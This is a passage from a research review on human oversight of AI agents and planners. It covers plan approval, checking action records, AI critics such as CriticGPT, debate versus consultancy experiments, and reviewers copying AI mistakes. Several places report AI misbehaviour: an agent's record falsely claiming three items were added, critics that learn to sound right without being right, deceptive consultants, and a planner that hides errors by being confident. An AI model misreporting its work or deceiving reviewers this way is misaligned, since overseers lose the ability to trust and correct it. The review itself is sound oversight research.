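Approving a plan can't be the only safeguard, because some flaws appear only when the agent acts. In the study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, the agent got the wrong result about a third of the time even when the plan was perfect (235 of 717 cases). Almost all of these failures happened because the agent filled in the wrong details, such as a date or an amount, or failed to produce a usable action.

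On the Japan trip task, people who could approve or correct each action got the correct result 23% of the time, compared with 6% for people who left everything to the agent. This offers some support for the small, monitored steps in Drexler's design, though more than three-quarters of the people who could check each action still let the wrong itinerary through. On the other tasks, checking each action made no clear difference. People couldn't change the plan once execution had begun, so those who noticed that the currency plan was missing a trade couldn't fix it.

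In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) let people move back and forth between planning and execution. They gave 13 people at an industrial research laboratory eight questions each, such as the average number of chapters in a Harry Potter book or the distance between two basketball players' birthplaces. Each question came with a plan that might contain errors, drawn as a diagram of connected steps for several specialised agents. Participants had to correct the plan and produce the right answer.

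Participants succeeded 71% of the time with basic editing tools and 64% with more advanced ones. Their finished plans scored 2.9 and 2.8 out of 3 for containing the essential steps. A plan can therefore include nearly every essential step and still lead to a wrong answer, for instance because a step receives the wrong input. The researchers scored the answers and finished plans, not how many of the original errors people noticed, so these figures aren't detection rates.

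Ten of the 13 participants tried to correct the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to find out what needed fixing. Both groups eventually alternated between editing and running. Running a plan to find its flaws is sensible when the plan is harmless, but reviewers can't do this when a failed attempt would be dangerous or impossible to undo.

Participants also became less careful over time. Sessions lasted from 70 minutes to almost three hours, and by the second half many had stopped checking intermediate results and accepted anything that looked plausible. Their trust in the AI's editing tools also grew during the sessions.

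Deciding how often to check an agent's work is hard. If an error in any step spoils the result, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing a 20-step task correctly. A user who checks only at the end may have to search through all 20 steps and redo most of them, but confirming every step may save little effort over doing the task without the agent. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes interviews and trials with eight people who used such agents. They usually looked for an error by reading the agent's history from beginning to end. Although they could take control at any moment, six said they were still unsure when to look.

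*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers rarely monitored coding agents as they worked and mostly reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

### Checking the record afterwards

An agent's action record lists what the agent did, often with its reasons and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such records help people find errors. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that can operate a web browser.

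In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, watch it work, take over the browser and read the record of its actions. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

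These counts combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to correct them, but some details show what people noticed. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and guessed it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two of the 12 realised that the agent had assumed the family didn't live in Washington, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the official website but trusted it anyway.

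The record itself can also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, it listed three items as added to the basket when the basket contained only two, and the participant believed it. Someone who reads only the agent's account of its work can't catch this kind of error.

In the second study, people judged the results of finished tasks using one of three shorter summaries. The full record was still available.

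| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking could partly reflect how hard those tasks were. People's reasons for accepting wrong results are more informative. They often said that the agent's process looked reasonable or that they would have done the task similarly.

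A reasonable process is weak evidence because most of the errors weren't in the choice of steps. In the first study, the agent looking for appetisers opened the right page on the right website, but usually didn't scroll down far enough to see all the recipes. A flowchart with a box for "search the recipe page" would look the same whether or not the agent had scrolled far enough. The programmers in Kaufman's study missed errors in the logic of assertions for much the same reason.

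An action record also directs attention to the path the agent took. It shows the sources the agent used but not the better ones it ignored, and one participant complained that they could only check along that path. People checked things that were easy to verify, like arithmetic and whether screenshots matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Seeing the steps still helped some participants, who found errors by noticing that a step was missing. Several participants found the checklist confusing because it separated the result from the steps that produced it.

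The third study tested a display that combined the checklist with the full record and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new people each judged four results with this display and four with the original one, and half of the results in each set were wrong. They caught errors faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the original.

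Judging by the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results (54%) with each display, which is similar to the rates in the code experiments. The small improvement came from people accepting every correct result with the new display, whereas they rejected two with the old one.

The new display also made people more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. With the new display, they were even more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one, which averaged 4.2. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green tick beside each completed requirement contributed to this. The researchers had written the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. The study was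 small and these estimates are uncertain, but a clearer display of an agent's claims is unlikely to help much if the claims are false.

Wu and colleagues had more success with a diagram. They turned finished agent runs into a graph of how each step's output fed into later ones, and asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review runs that contained errors. People found more errors with the graph than without it, including some that were impossible to see in the final output. This is consistent with the poor result for flowcharts, because Wu and colleagues compared their graph with having no graph, while Grunde-McLaughlin's flowchart was compared with other summaries. Participants in Wu's study also succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence, so the graph may have helped by showing them where to look rather than by convincing them that the process made sense.

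### How small and familiar these plans are

The plans in these experiments were much smaller than the ones that would matter most. The everyday plans had two to four main steps, and the block puzzles had at most five blocks. In Grunde-McLaughlin's last study, people had about five minutes to check each result. A plan for aligning a superintelligence, or for the kind of pivotal act Yudkowsky describes, might involve thousands of decisions over months or years.

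The tasks were also familiar. Anyone who has booked a flight knows roughly what the steps should be and can notice when one is missing. People could therefore have understood most of the flaws they missed if someone had explained how the agent worked or pointed out its assumptions. No participant had to judge a plan that depended on facts unknown to human experts, and none of the agents in these studies tried to hide a flaw.

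More capable planners make fewer errors on tasks this simple. When He, Kim and colleagues had three OpenAI models write 200 plans each, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans, GPT-4o-mini 28 and GPT-5-mini five. If a reviewer caught 60% of faulty plans and rejected 10% of sound ones, about 13% of the approved plans would be faulty with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% with GPT-5-mini. All of that improvement comes from the planner, and it is little evidence about harder plans, where the same models may fail more often and in ways that are harder to see.

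## Whether AI critics and debates help people find flaws

AI critics help people find more flaws in summaries and code. Debates between two AI systems usually help people more than advice from a single system. Debates have helped most when the debaters could show people verified quotations from a text those people hadn't read. Even several AI critics together miss some flaws, and they tend to miss the same ones.

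### Critics for summaries

A critic is an AI model that reads a piece of work and comments on its flaws. Leike, who favours using critics to help people review work, co-wrote the papers on the two main early experiments, both done at OpenAI.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate human-written criticisms of short summaries. They then asked people to list every problem they could find in a summary. Some people also saw up to eight criticisms from the model, sorted by how helpful the model rated them, and could adopt any with a click.

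People with this help listed about 50% more problems and took only slightly longer. The writers of some summaries had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. People found these flaws 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it.

People with AI help might list more problems just because they have become less choosy. To check this, the writers of the misleading summaries judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 73% of the criticisms from people without help and 71% from people with it, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. People with help also criticised more of the AI-written summaries (78%, compared with 54% for people without it), but the experiment doesn't provide a false alarm rate because nobody established how many of those summaries were flawed.

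### Critics for code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used a more elaborate method to train a critic called CriticGPT:

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractors rated several critiques of the altered code.
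3. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score highly.
4. When CriticGPT reviewed new code, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and chose one that combined a high score with a long list of problems.

Critics trained with RLHF could learn to sound right without being right, as the models in Wen's experiment did. The inserted bugs reduce this risk because raters know of at least one real flaw that a good critique should mention. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automatic tests.

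CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. A critic might therefore help with both flaws people overlook and flaws they wouldn't recognise. When CriticGPT reviewed an answer to Perry's task about opening files from one permitted folder, it flagged that checking only the start of a file's path is insecure, which most of Perry's participants had missed.

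Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for bugs that people had inserted, but only 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made. The ChatGPT bugs were easier for people to find, because the set included only those that contractors had already noticed. The inserted bugs were harder to find, but they were the kinds of mistake that people think of planting. Neither set included ChatGPT bugs that everyone had missed.

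To look for errors that people had missed, McAleese and colleagues ran an AI critic on answers that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of which didn't involve code. In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a person who read its critique agreed that the problem was serious. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they marked down only 6% as severely. This comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and its argument may have persuaded some people. Even so, the critic probably found many real errors that the first contractor had missed.

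AI critics also report problems that don't exist or are trivial. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. People working with CriticGPT wrote reviews that were more complete than those of people working alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. Their reviews contained fewer nonexistent or trivial problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. So the person helped mainly by filtering out bad comments, much as inspection meetings do.

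These experiments measured the quality of criticisms, not whether people then approved or rejected the work. A reviewer could read an accurate criticism and still decide the flaw didn't matter.

### What AI reviewers catch now

Both of these critics are long out of date. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents built on eight recent models on 265 real code changes that had introduced security flaws into widely used software, such as Firefox. The agents could read the rest of the project's code but had no description of the flaw, and they received credit only if they explained its cause.

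The best agent, which used Grok 4.6, found 78.1% of the flaws. Three others found between 74% and 76%, and the weakest found 32.5%. Together, the eight agents found 91.3%. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A person who investigated that report might still have found the real flaw, so the scores may somewhat understate how useful the agents are to reviewers.

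Yang and colleagues also gave the agents a version of each change in which developers had repaired the flaw. Grok 4.6 still reported at least one problem in 92.5% of the repaired versions, with an average of 3.0 findings per change, compared with 3.1 for the flawed versions. Some of these findings may have been other real flaws, so the 92.5% isn't a false alarm rate. Still, a reviewer who rejected every change Grok criticised would reject almost everything. Somebody has to judge the individual findings, and Grok listed the known flaw first in only about half of the flawed changes.

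Agents were worse at finding flaws that went beyond a local slip. They found an average of 73% of memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, but 52% of logic errors. They found 70% of flaws whose cause was in one file and 39% of those whose cause was spread over five or more. Serious flaws in a plan may well resemble the harder cases, since they can depend on the way many separate decisions fit together.

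No people took this test, so it doesn't show how much better a person would do with one of these agents.

### How debate works

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge. They hoped debate would reward honesty, because each system can expose the other's false claims. The method works only if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

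Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a baseline. In consultancy, the judge talks to a single adviser, the consultant, who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time. This represents the worst case of RLHF, in which an adviser tries to persuade people whether or not it is right. The AI assistant in Jones's experiments was in effect a consultant.

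### Experiments with stories

The early human experiments asked judges to choose between two answers to a difficult question about a science-fiction story.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 194 online workers had 90 seconds to look at a story of about 5,000 words. Some saw only the story, some also saw relevant extracts, and others saw the extracts and a human-written argument for each answer. The extracts made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

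The researchers suspected this was because the two sides never replied to each other. So in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments, selected better judges and gave them up to five minutes. Judges answered 74.8% of the questions correctly without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that may be due to chance.

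Michael and colleagues got a better result by hiding the story from the judges. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debating team, could quote short passages, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that judges knew they were real. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. When judges of consultancies got the answer wrong, it was most often because a dishonest consultant had withheld the key evidence, which an opponent could have produced.

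When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges chose the right answer 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 argued poorly and repeated its quotations. It was also bad at lying, and judges chose the right answer in 87% of the consultancies where it defended the wrong one. Debate may therefore help more when advisers are good at deceiving judges.

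In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the AI debaters more persuasive by having them write 16 versions of each argument and use the one a preference model rated most convincing. Human judges, again without the story, were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers. The most common cause of mistakes in debates was a weak argument for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations.

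### Experiments on real-world questions

More recent experiments have tested debate on real-world questions on which judges may already have opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. Participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, before and after talking to AI advisers that cited sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

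In the consultancies, where people heard from a single adviser, they rejected its position 37% of the time when it was wrong and 16% when it was right, according to the published breakdown. That gives a d′ of about 0.67, close to the figure for people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot. Debate particularly helped people with mainstream views keep right answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

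*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported the largest of these experiments, with 507 people in five groups. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no hidden text to quote from. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while with a consultant it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

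The gain from debate looks larger than it probably is, because that group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. Two other groups read a debate before discussing it, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. The average gain across the three groups was about ten percentage points. The final gap between debate and consultancy was nine points. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 80 to 90 people each, so chance alone could explain that gap, but it is consistent with the results from Rahman and Khan.

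| Experiment | Who argued | What judges could see of the source | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | The whole story, for up to five minutes | 74.8% (no arguments) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verified quotations | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
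| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Verified quotations | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Citations | 60.0% (consultancy) | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No source text | 48.8% (consultancy) | 57.6% |

### Why the results differ

The negative and positive results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Parrish's judges could look at the story themselves, and adding arguments didn't help them further. The other judges depended on what advisers told them, and most did better with two opposed advisers than with one. Debate may therefore help reviewers little when they can check the work directly, and more when they can't.

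Verified quotations probably explain much of the high accuracy in the experiments with hidden stories. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct, and judges would have no way to know. Judges were much less accurate in Carro's experiment, which had no such quotations, although the people and questions were also different. Debates about plans may often lack this kind of evidence, because there is no record yet of how the plan turns out.

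In Khan's experiment, judges were equally accurate whether they asked questions during the debate or only read a finished transcript. An organisation could therefore have several people judge the same transcript. In Carro's experiment, groups that voted separately, with more weight for confident members, were right 65.3% of the time. Discussing the debate before voting didn't make people more accurate, much as meetings added little to code inspections.

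Judges' confidence was a better guide to accuracy in these experiments than in most of those on code and agents. Khan and colleagues found that when they kept only verdicts in which judges were at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and 94% of those verdicts were right. The same rule raised accuracy to only 74% in Carro's experiment. Leike's proposal to discard whatever reviewers can't evaluate would work fairly well in Khan's experiment, but would still let through many errors in Carro's.

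### Whether people look only where the critic points

An AI critic could make reviewers worse at finding the flaws it misses. If people treat its comments as a complete list, they may stop searching for themselves.

Both OpenAI experiments show signs that people search less for flaws when they are given a model's criticisms. When contractors received a review that CriticGPT had already filled in, they often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own. In the experiment with summaries, people adopted about as many of the model's criticisms as other people found without help, but their total was only 50% higher, so they must have written about half as many of their own. Some of the criticisms they didn't write probably duplicated ones the model had already listed, so this doesn't prove that they searched less.

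Saunders and colleagues also counted new valid criticisms. People with AI help produced an average of 0.24 per summary, compared with 0.18 for people without it. This is slightly reassuring, but the margins of error overlap, and some of these criticisms may have come from the model.

A good AI critic can help even if reviewers stop searching for flaws themselves. Suppose a piece of work contains 100 flaws, and a reviewer working alone would find 50. A critic marks 70, and the reviewer confirms them all. If the reviewer searches for the other 30 as well as before, they find 15 more, for a total of 85. If they stop searching, they end up with 70, which is still more than they would find alone. But if a weak critic marks only 30 flaws, a reviewer who stops searching finds 20 fewer than they would alone. Checking only what the critic marks is therefore more dangerous when the critic is bad at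 finding the kind of flaw that matters.

Reviewers could avoid much of the problem by writing down their own findings before they see the critic's. To measure the problem, experimenters could insert flaws, have the critic mark only some of them, and check whether people find fewer of the unmarked flaws than they would without a critic. Neither OpenAI experiment did this.

### Whether critics share the Planner's blind spots

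A critic may also miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the work, especially if the two had similar training. Shared mistakes are hard to correct, as Huang's specialists found with their first AI checker.

Saunders and colleagues tested models that criticised their own summaries. People found flaws in fewer of the larger models' summaries, but the larger models were also better at criticising their own work. The models could sometimes tell that a summary was flawed without explaining the flaw in a way that people could use, and this gap wasn't clearly smaller in larger models.

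Using critics from different developers can catch more flaws, but it doesn't remove the blind spots they share. In Yang's test, the three best agents came from three companies and together found 90% of the flaws, compared with 78% for the best one alone. The other five agents found only four more, and none of the eight found the remaining 23. If their misses had been independent, fewer than one flaw would have been missed by all eight.

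This overlap may arise because the critics were trained in similar ways. The remaining flaws may also have been especially hard to find, or the AI that marked the answers may have wrongly rejected some correct explanations. Yang and colleagues couldn't separate these causes. The flaws came from the histories of established software projects, so people probably made most of them. The test therefore shows that critics tend to miss the same flaws, but not whether they are especially likely to miss flaws made by a related AI.

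Yang and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5.5 with a more thorough security procedure from Anthropic. The procedure finished running for 22 of the shared misses and found six of them. But each of those six reports contained between 14 and 32 findings, and a human reviewer would have had to work out which one mattered.

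## Whether AI assistance makes reviewers repeat the AI's mistakes

AI assistance often makes people more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy can then stay about the same even though they catch fewer of the AI's errors. AI critics and debaters are meant to expose flaws, but much AI help takes the form of a conversation, a suggested answer, or a partly completed task. The most promising alternative so far is to show people evidence without telling them the AI's conclusion.

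### A chatbot that is often wrong

The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic is the best-known success for this kind of help. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, whereas a full sandwiching experiment would have experts judge the results.

Some of the questions came from exams in many specialised subjects. The others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and people had five minutes for each, too little time to read the story. They could question the model however they liked.

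| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimates for skilled people | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people alone or the model alone. Some asked about each possible answer in a fresh conversation and looked for inconsistencies. Others asked for a quotation from the story and checked it against the text.

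These results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had hired five for each but dropped the best one, who did better alone than the model. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, although their accuracy hardly improved. When the four people's combined answer to an exam question carried the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

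### Answering what you know and copying the rest

Recchia and colleagues suspect that this success came partly from people answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest. As a rough calculation, suppose someone knows the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guesses the others. With four options per question, they would get about 57% right alone, as Bowman's participants did. If they instead copy the model whenever they don't know, and the model gets 57% of those questions right, they would score about 76%, almost exactly what people with the model achieved. The calculation optimistically assumes that people always recognize when they don't know an answer, and that the questions they can't answer are no harder than average for the model. But it shows that people could have outscored the model without judging any of its arguments.

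The conversation transcripts fit this explanation. On exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. This suggests that many of the right answers came from people who needed little help. It doesn't mean that the conversations did harm, because people naturally talk longer about harder questions.

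The story questions showed no such pattern. People couldn't have known many of those answers in advance, so checking quotations may have helped. This is encouraging for work that reviewers can check against a source.

A reviewer who copies the model's answer whenever they are unsure catches an error only if they already knew the right answer. The model in Bowman's experiment often gave wrong answers to questions that people could answer. A better model makes fewer errors of that kind. Once a model correctly answers every question its reviewers could answer without it, reviewers who copy it when unsure will approve all of its errors.

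### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

In the first experiment, 192 people chatted with a model before answering. They were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. People who first read AI-written arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which is not clearly different from the model's accuracy. According to the longer version of *Confirmation bias*, these arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

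Comparing 75% with 69% is a little unfair to the people. Somebody who always copies the model scores 75% but catches none of its errors, while somebody who catches 40% of its errors and rejects 21% of its right answers scores 69% and might be much more useful as a safeguard.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they estimated the chance that each possible answer was right, saw GPT-4's answer with an explanation, and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave final estimates. The researchers had told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half of the freelancers also received six AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

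People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, people without them 74%, and the model alone again 75%. Each person did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question, and was about as accurate as they would have been by copying the model's answers. For the questions the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

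The research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, leaned towards the AI's answer because the AI was usually right.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. But some increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose someone is 75% sure that an answer is right, and their research has a 30% chance of exposing an error if there is one and never makes a right answer look wrong. If they find no error, they should become 81% sure. People can become too confident if they overestimate how likely their research was to expose an error. For example, someone who doesn't understand a legal argument may read for 20 minutes with almost no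 chance of finding its flaw.

The research was still of some use. People moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Accuracy when the model is wrong

To find out whether help makes people repeat an AI's mistakes, researchers need to divide human accuracy into two parts. One is the chance that people give the right verdict when the model is wrong, and the other is the chance that they do so when the model is right. If the model is right on a share a of the questions, then

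overall accuracy = (1 − a) × accuracy when the model is wrong + a × accuracy when the model is right.

AI assistance can raise one part and lower the other, leaving the total almost unchanged. Shi and colleagues found this pattern in the largest collection of such data, which contains 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. The items included factual questions, possible deception by an AI and plans for a household robot.

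The study tested two kinds of help. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each but no confidence ratings. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest for the person. The table compares people's verdicts with the answers each model gave on its own. The figures for when the model was right are calculated from the other published results.

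| Kind of help | Right when the model was wrong | Right when the model was right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| Pre-filled subtasks from Gemini | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

Sonnet alone would get about 347 of every 1,000 items wrong. People without help gave the right verdict on 127 of those, while people who saw Sonnet's suggestions did so on only 71. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice this drop.

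When Sonnet favoured a wrong answer but another suggestion was right, people who picked one of the suggestions rarely picked the right one. They did so 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% of the time on a set about which of two replies a user had preferred. These tasks had two possible answers, so answering at random would have been right half the time. Since people couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, either its reasons for that answer must have been more persuasive or people were inclined to make the same mistake.

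In one example, a chatbot had told a user that they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. When the user asked about this, the chatbot replied that it had no information about their gender. All three people without help recognised the reply as deceptive. Sonnet's preferred suggestion was that the reply was truthful, and two of the three people who saw its suggestions agreed. Their screens also showed the correct answer and the reason for it.

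On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks in advance, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Dividing up a task can also create new mistakes. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director on its own, but three people who worked through its subtasks each started from a different suggested fact and gave a different wrong name. So some of the errors people made with help were not copied from the model's final answer.

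### How far to trust these comparisons

Shi and colleagues warn that the help may not have caused the changes in their figures. They collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people to conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Accuracy on detailed unsafe plans for the robot fell from about 90% without help to 81% with suggested answers and 85% with pre-filled subtasks. A few unusually careful people could account for some of the difference, because only 11 people gave all the unassisted verdicts on robot plans, compared with 21 and 43 in the other two groups.

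The harm from AI assistance may depend heavily on how good the assistant is. Neither assistant could search the web, although the models that Shi and colleagues used for comparison could on some factual questions. On one set of those questions, people's accuracy fell by 26 points when they saw Sonnet's suggestions. On questions about fair treatment of different groups, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

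In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found no sign that seeing an AI's suggested answers made people worse at catching its errors. They showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, on questions where the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% overall. It rose by 17 points where the AI was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, though the 5-point gain may be due to chance.

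Xu and colleagues also tried dividing questions into subtasks. This helped with questions about long stories, even though the AI answered almost all of the subtasks itself. Perhaps the subtasks directed people's attention to the right details. But the method failed completely on a small number of questions about deception, because the AI's subtasks covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening, and not whether the other AI was behaving deceptively. A reviewer who approves each step of a plan separately could likewise overlook the purpose of the whole plan.

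### What people can still add

People working without help get some items right that the AI gets wrong, so their judgement can add to the AI's. In Shi's data, unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. Always choosing whichever of the two was right would raise accuracy from 65.3% for Sonnet alone to 78.0%. People also complemented Sonnet better than Gemini did, because Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's. This supports keeping people involved even when another AI would be more accurate than they are.

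It is hard to know when to believe the person. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and confidence measures. Even when they used the best available rule for each one, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, partly because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items.

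Older research suggests that reviewers repeating the AI's mistakes is a common problem. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

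In one study, an AI identified 73% of fake hotel reviews correctly, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. On photographs of birds in the same study, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people may be poor at judging when to trust a Planner much more capable than they are. However, most of these experiments used older, narrower systems, and almost all of them left the final decision to a person who had seen the AI's input. Explanations and confidence scores made no detectable difference to the results.

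### Showing evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had more success by changing both which questions went to people and what those people saw. People and an AI fact-checker checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, and a majority vote of people judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on only 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

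They then tested nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Only showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, improved their accuracy overall. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was no lower than without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right, at up to 86%, but significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

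With evidence and a majority vote, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain some of this gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, people working alone had become much more accurate, and seeing the evidence no longer improved accuracy. Assistance that included the AI's verdict and confidence now made people less accurate overall.

The method also depends on the AI being less confident where it might be wrong. Based on the published figures, the AI made about 236 errors, but people checked only the sentences where it was less confident, which contained about 111 of them. Nobody reviewed the other 125, which made up three-quarters of the errors that remained at the end. A Planner that is confident in its errors, or that understates its uncertainty, would keep its most important errors away from reviewers.

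Evidence can also be selective. In Jain's experiment, a program guaranteed that the quotations came from the web pages, but a plan may have no independent source to quote. Sources seem to help in other settings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when the answers listed sources.

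### Making people commit first

Reviewers could also record their own verdict before they see the AI's. Some of Bowman's participants did something similar by asking the model for separate facts before asking for its answer, and one said this helped them avoid being led into a false belief.

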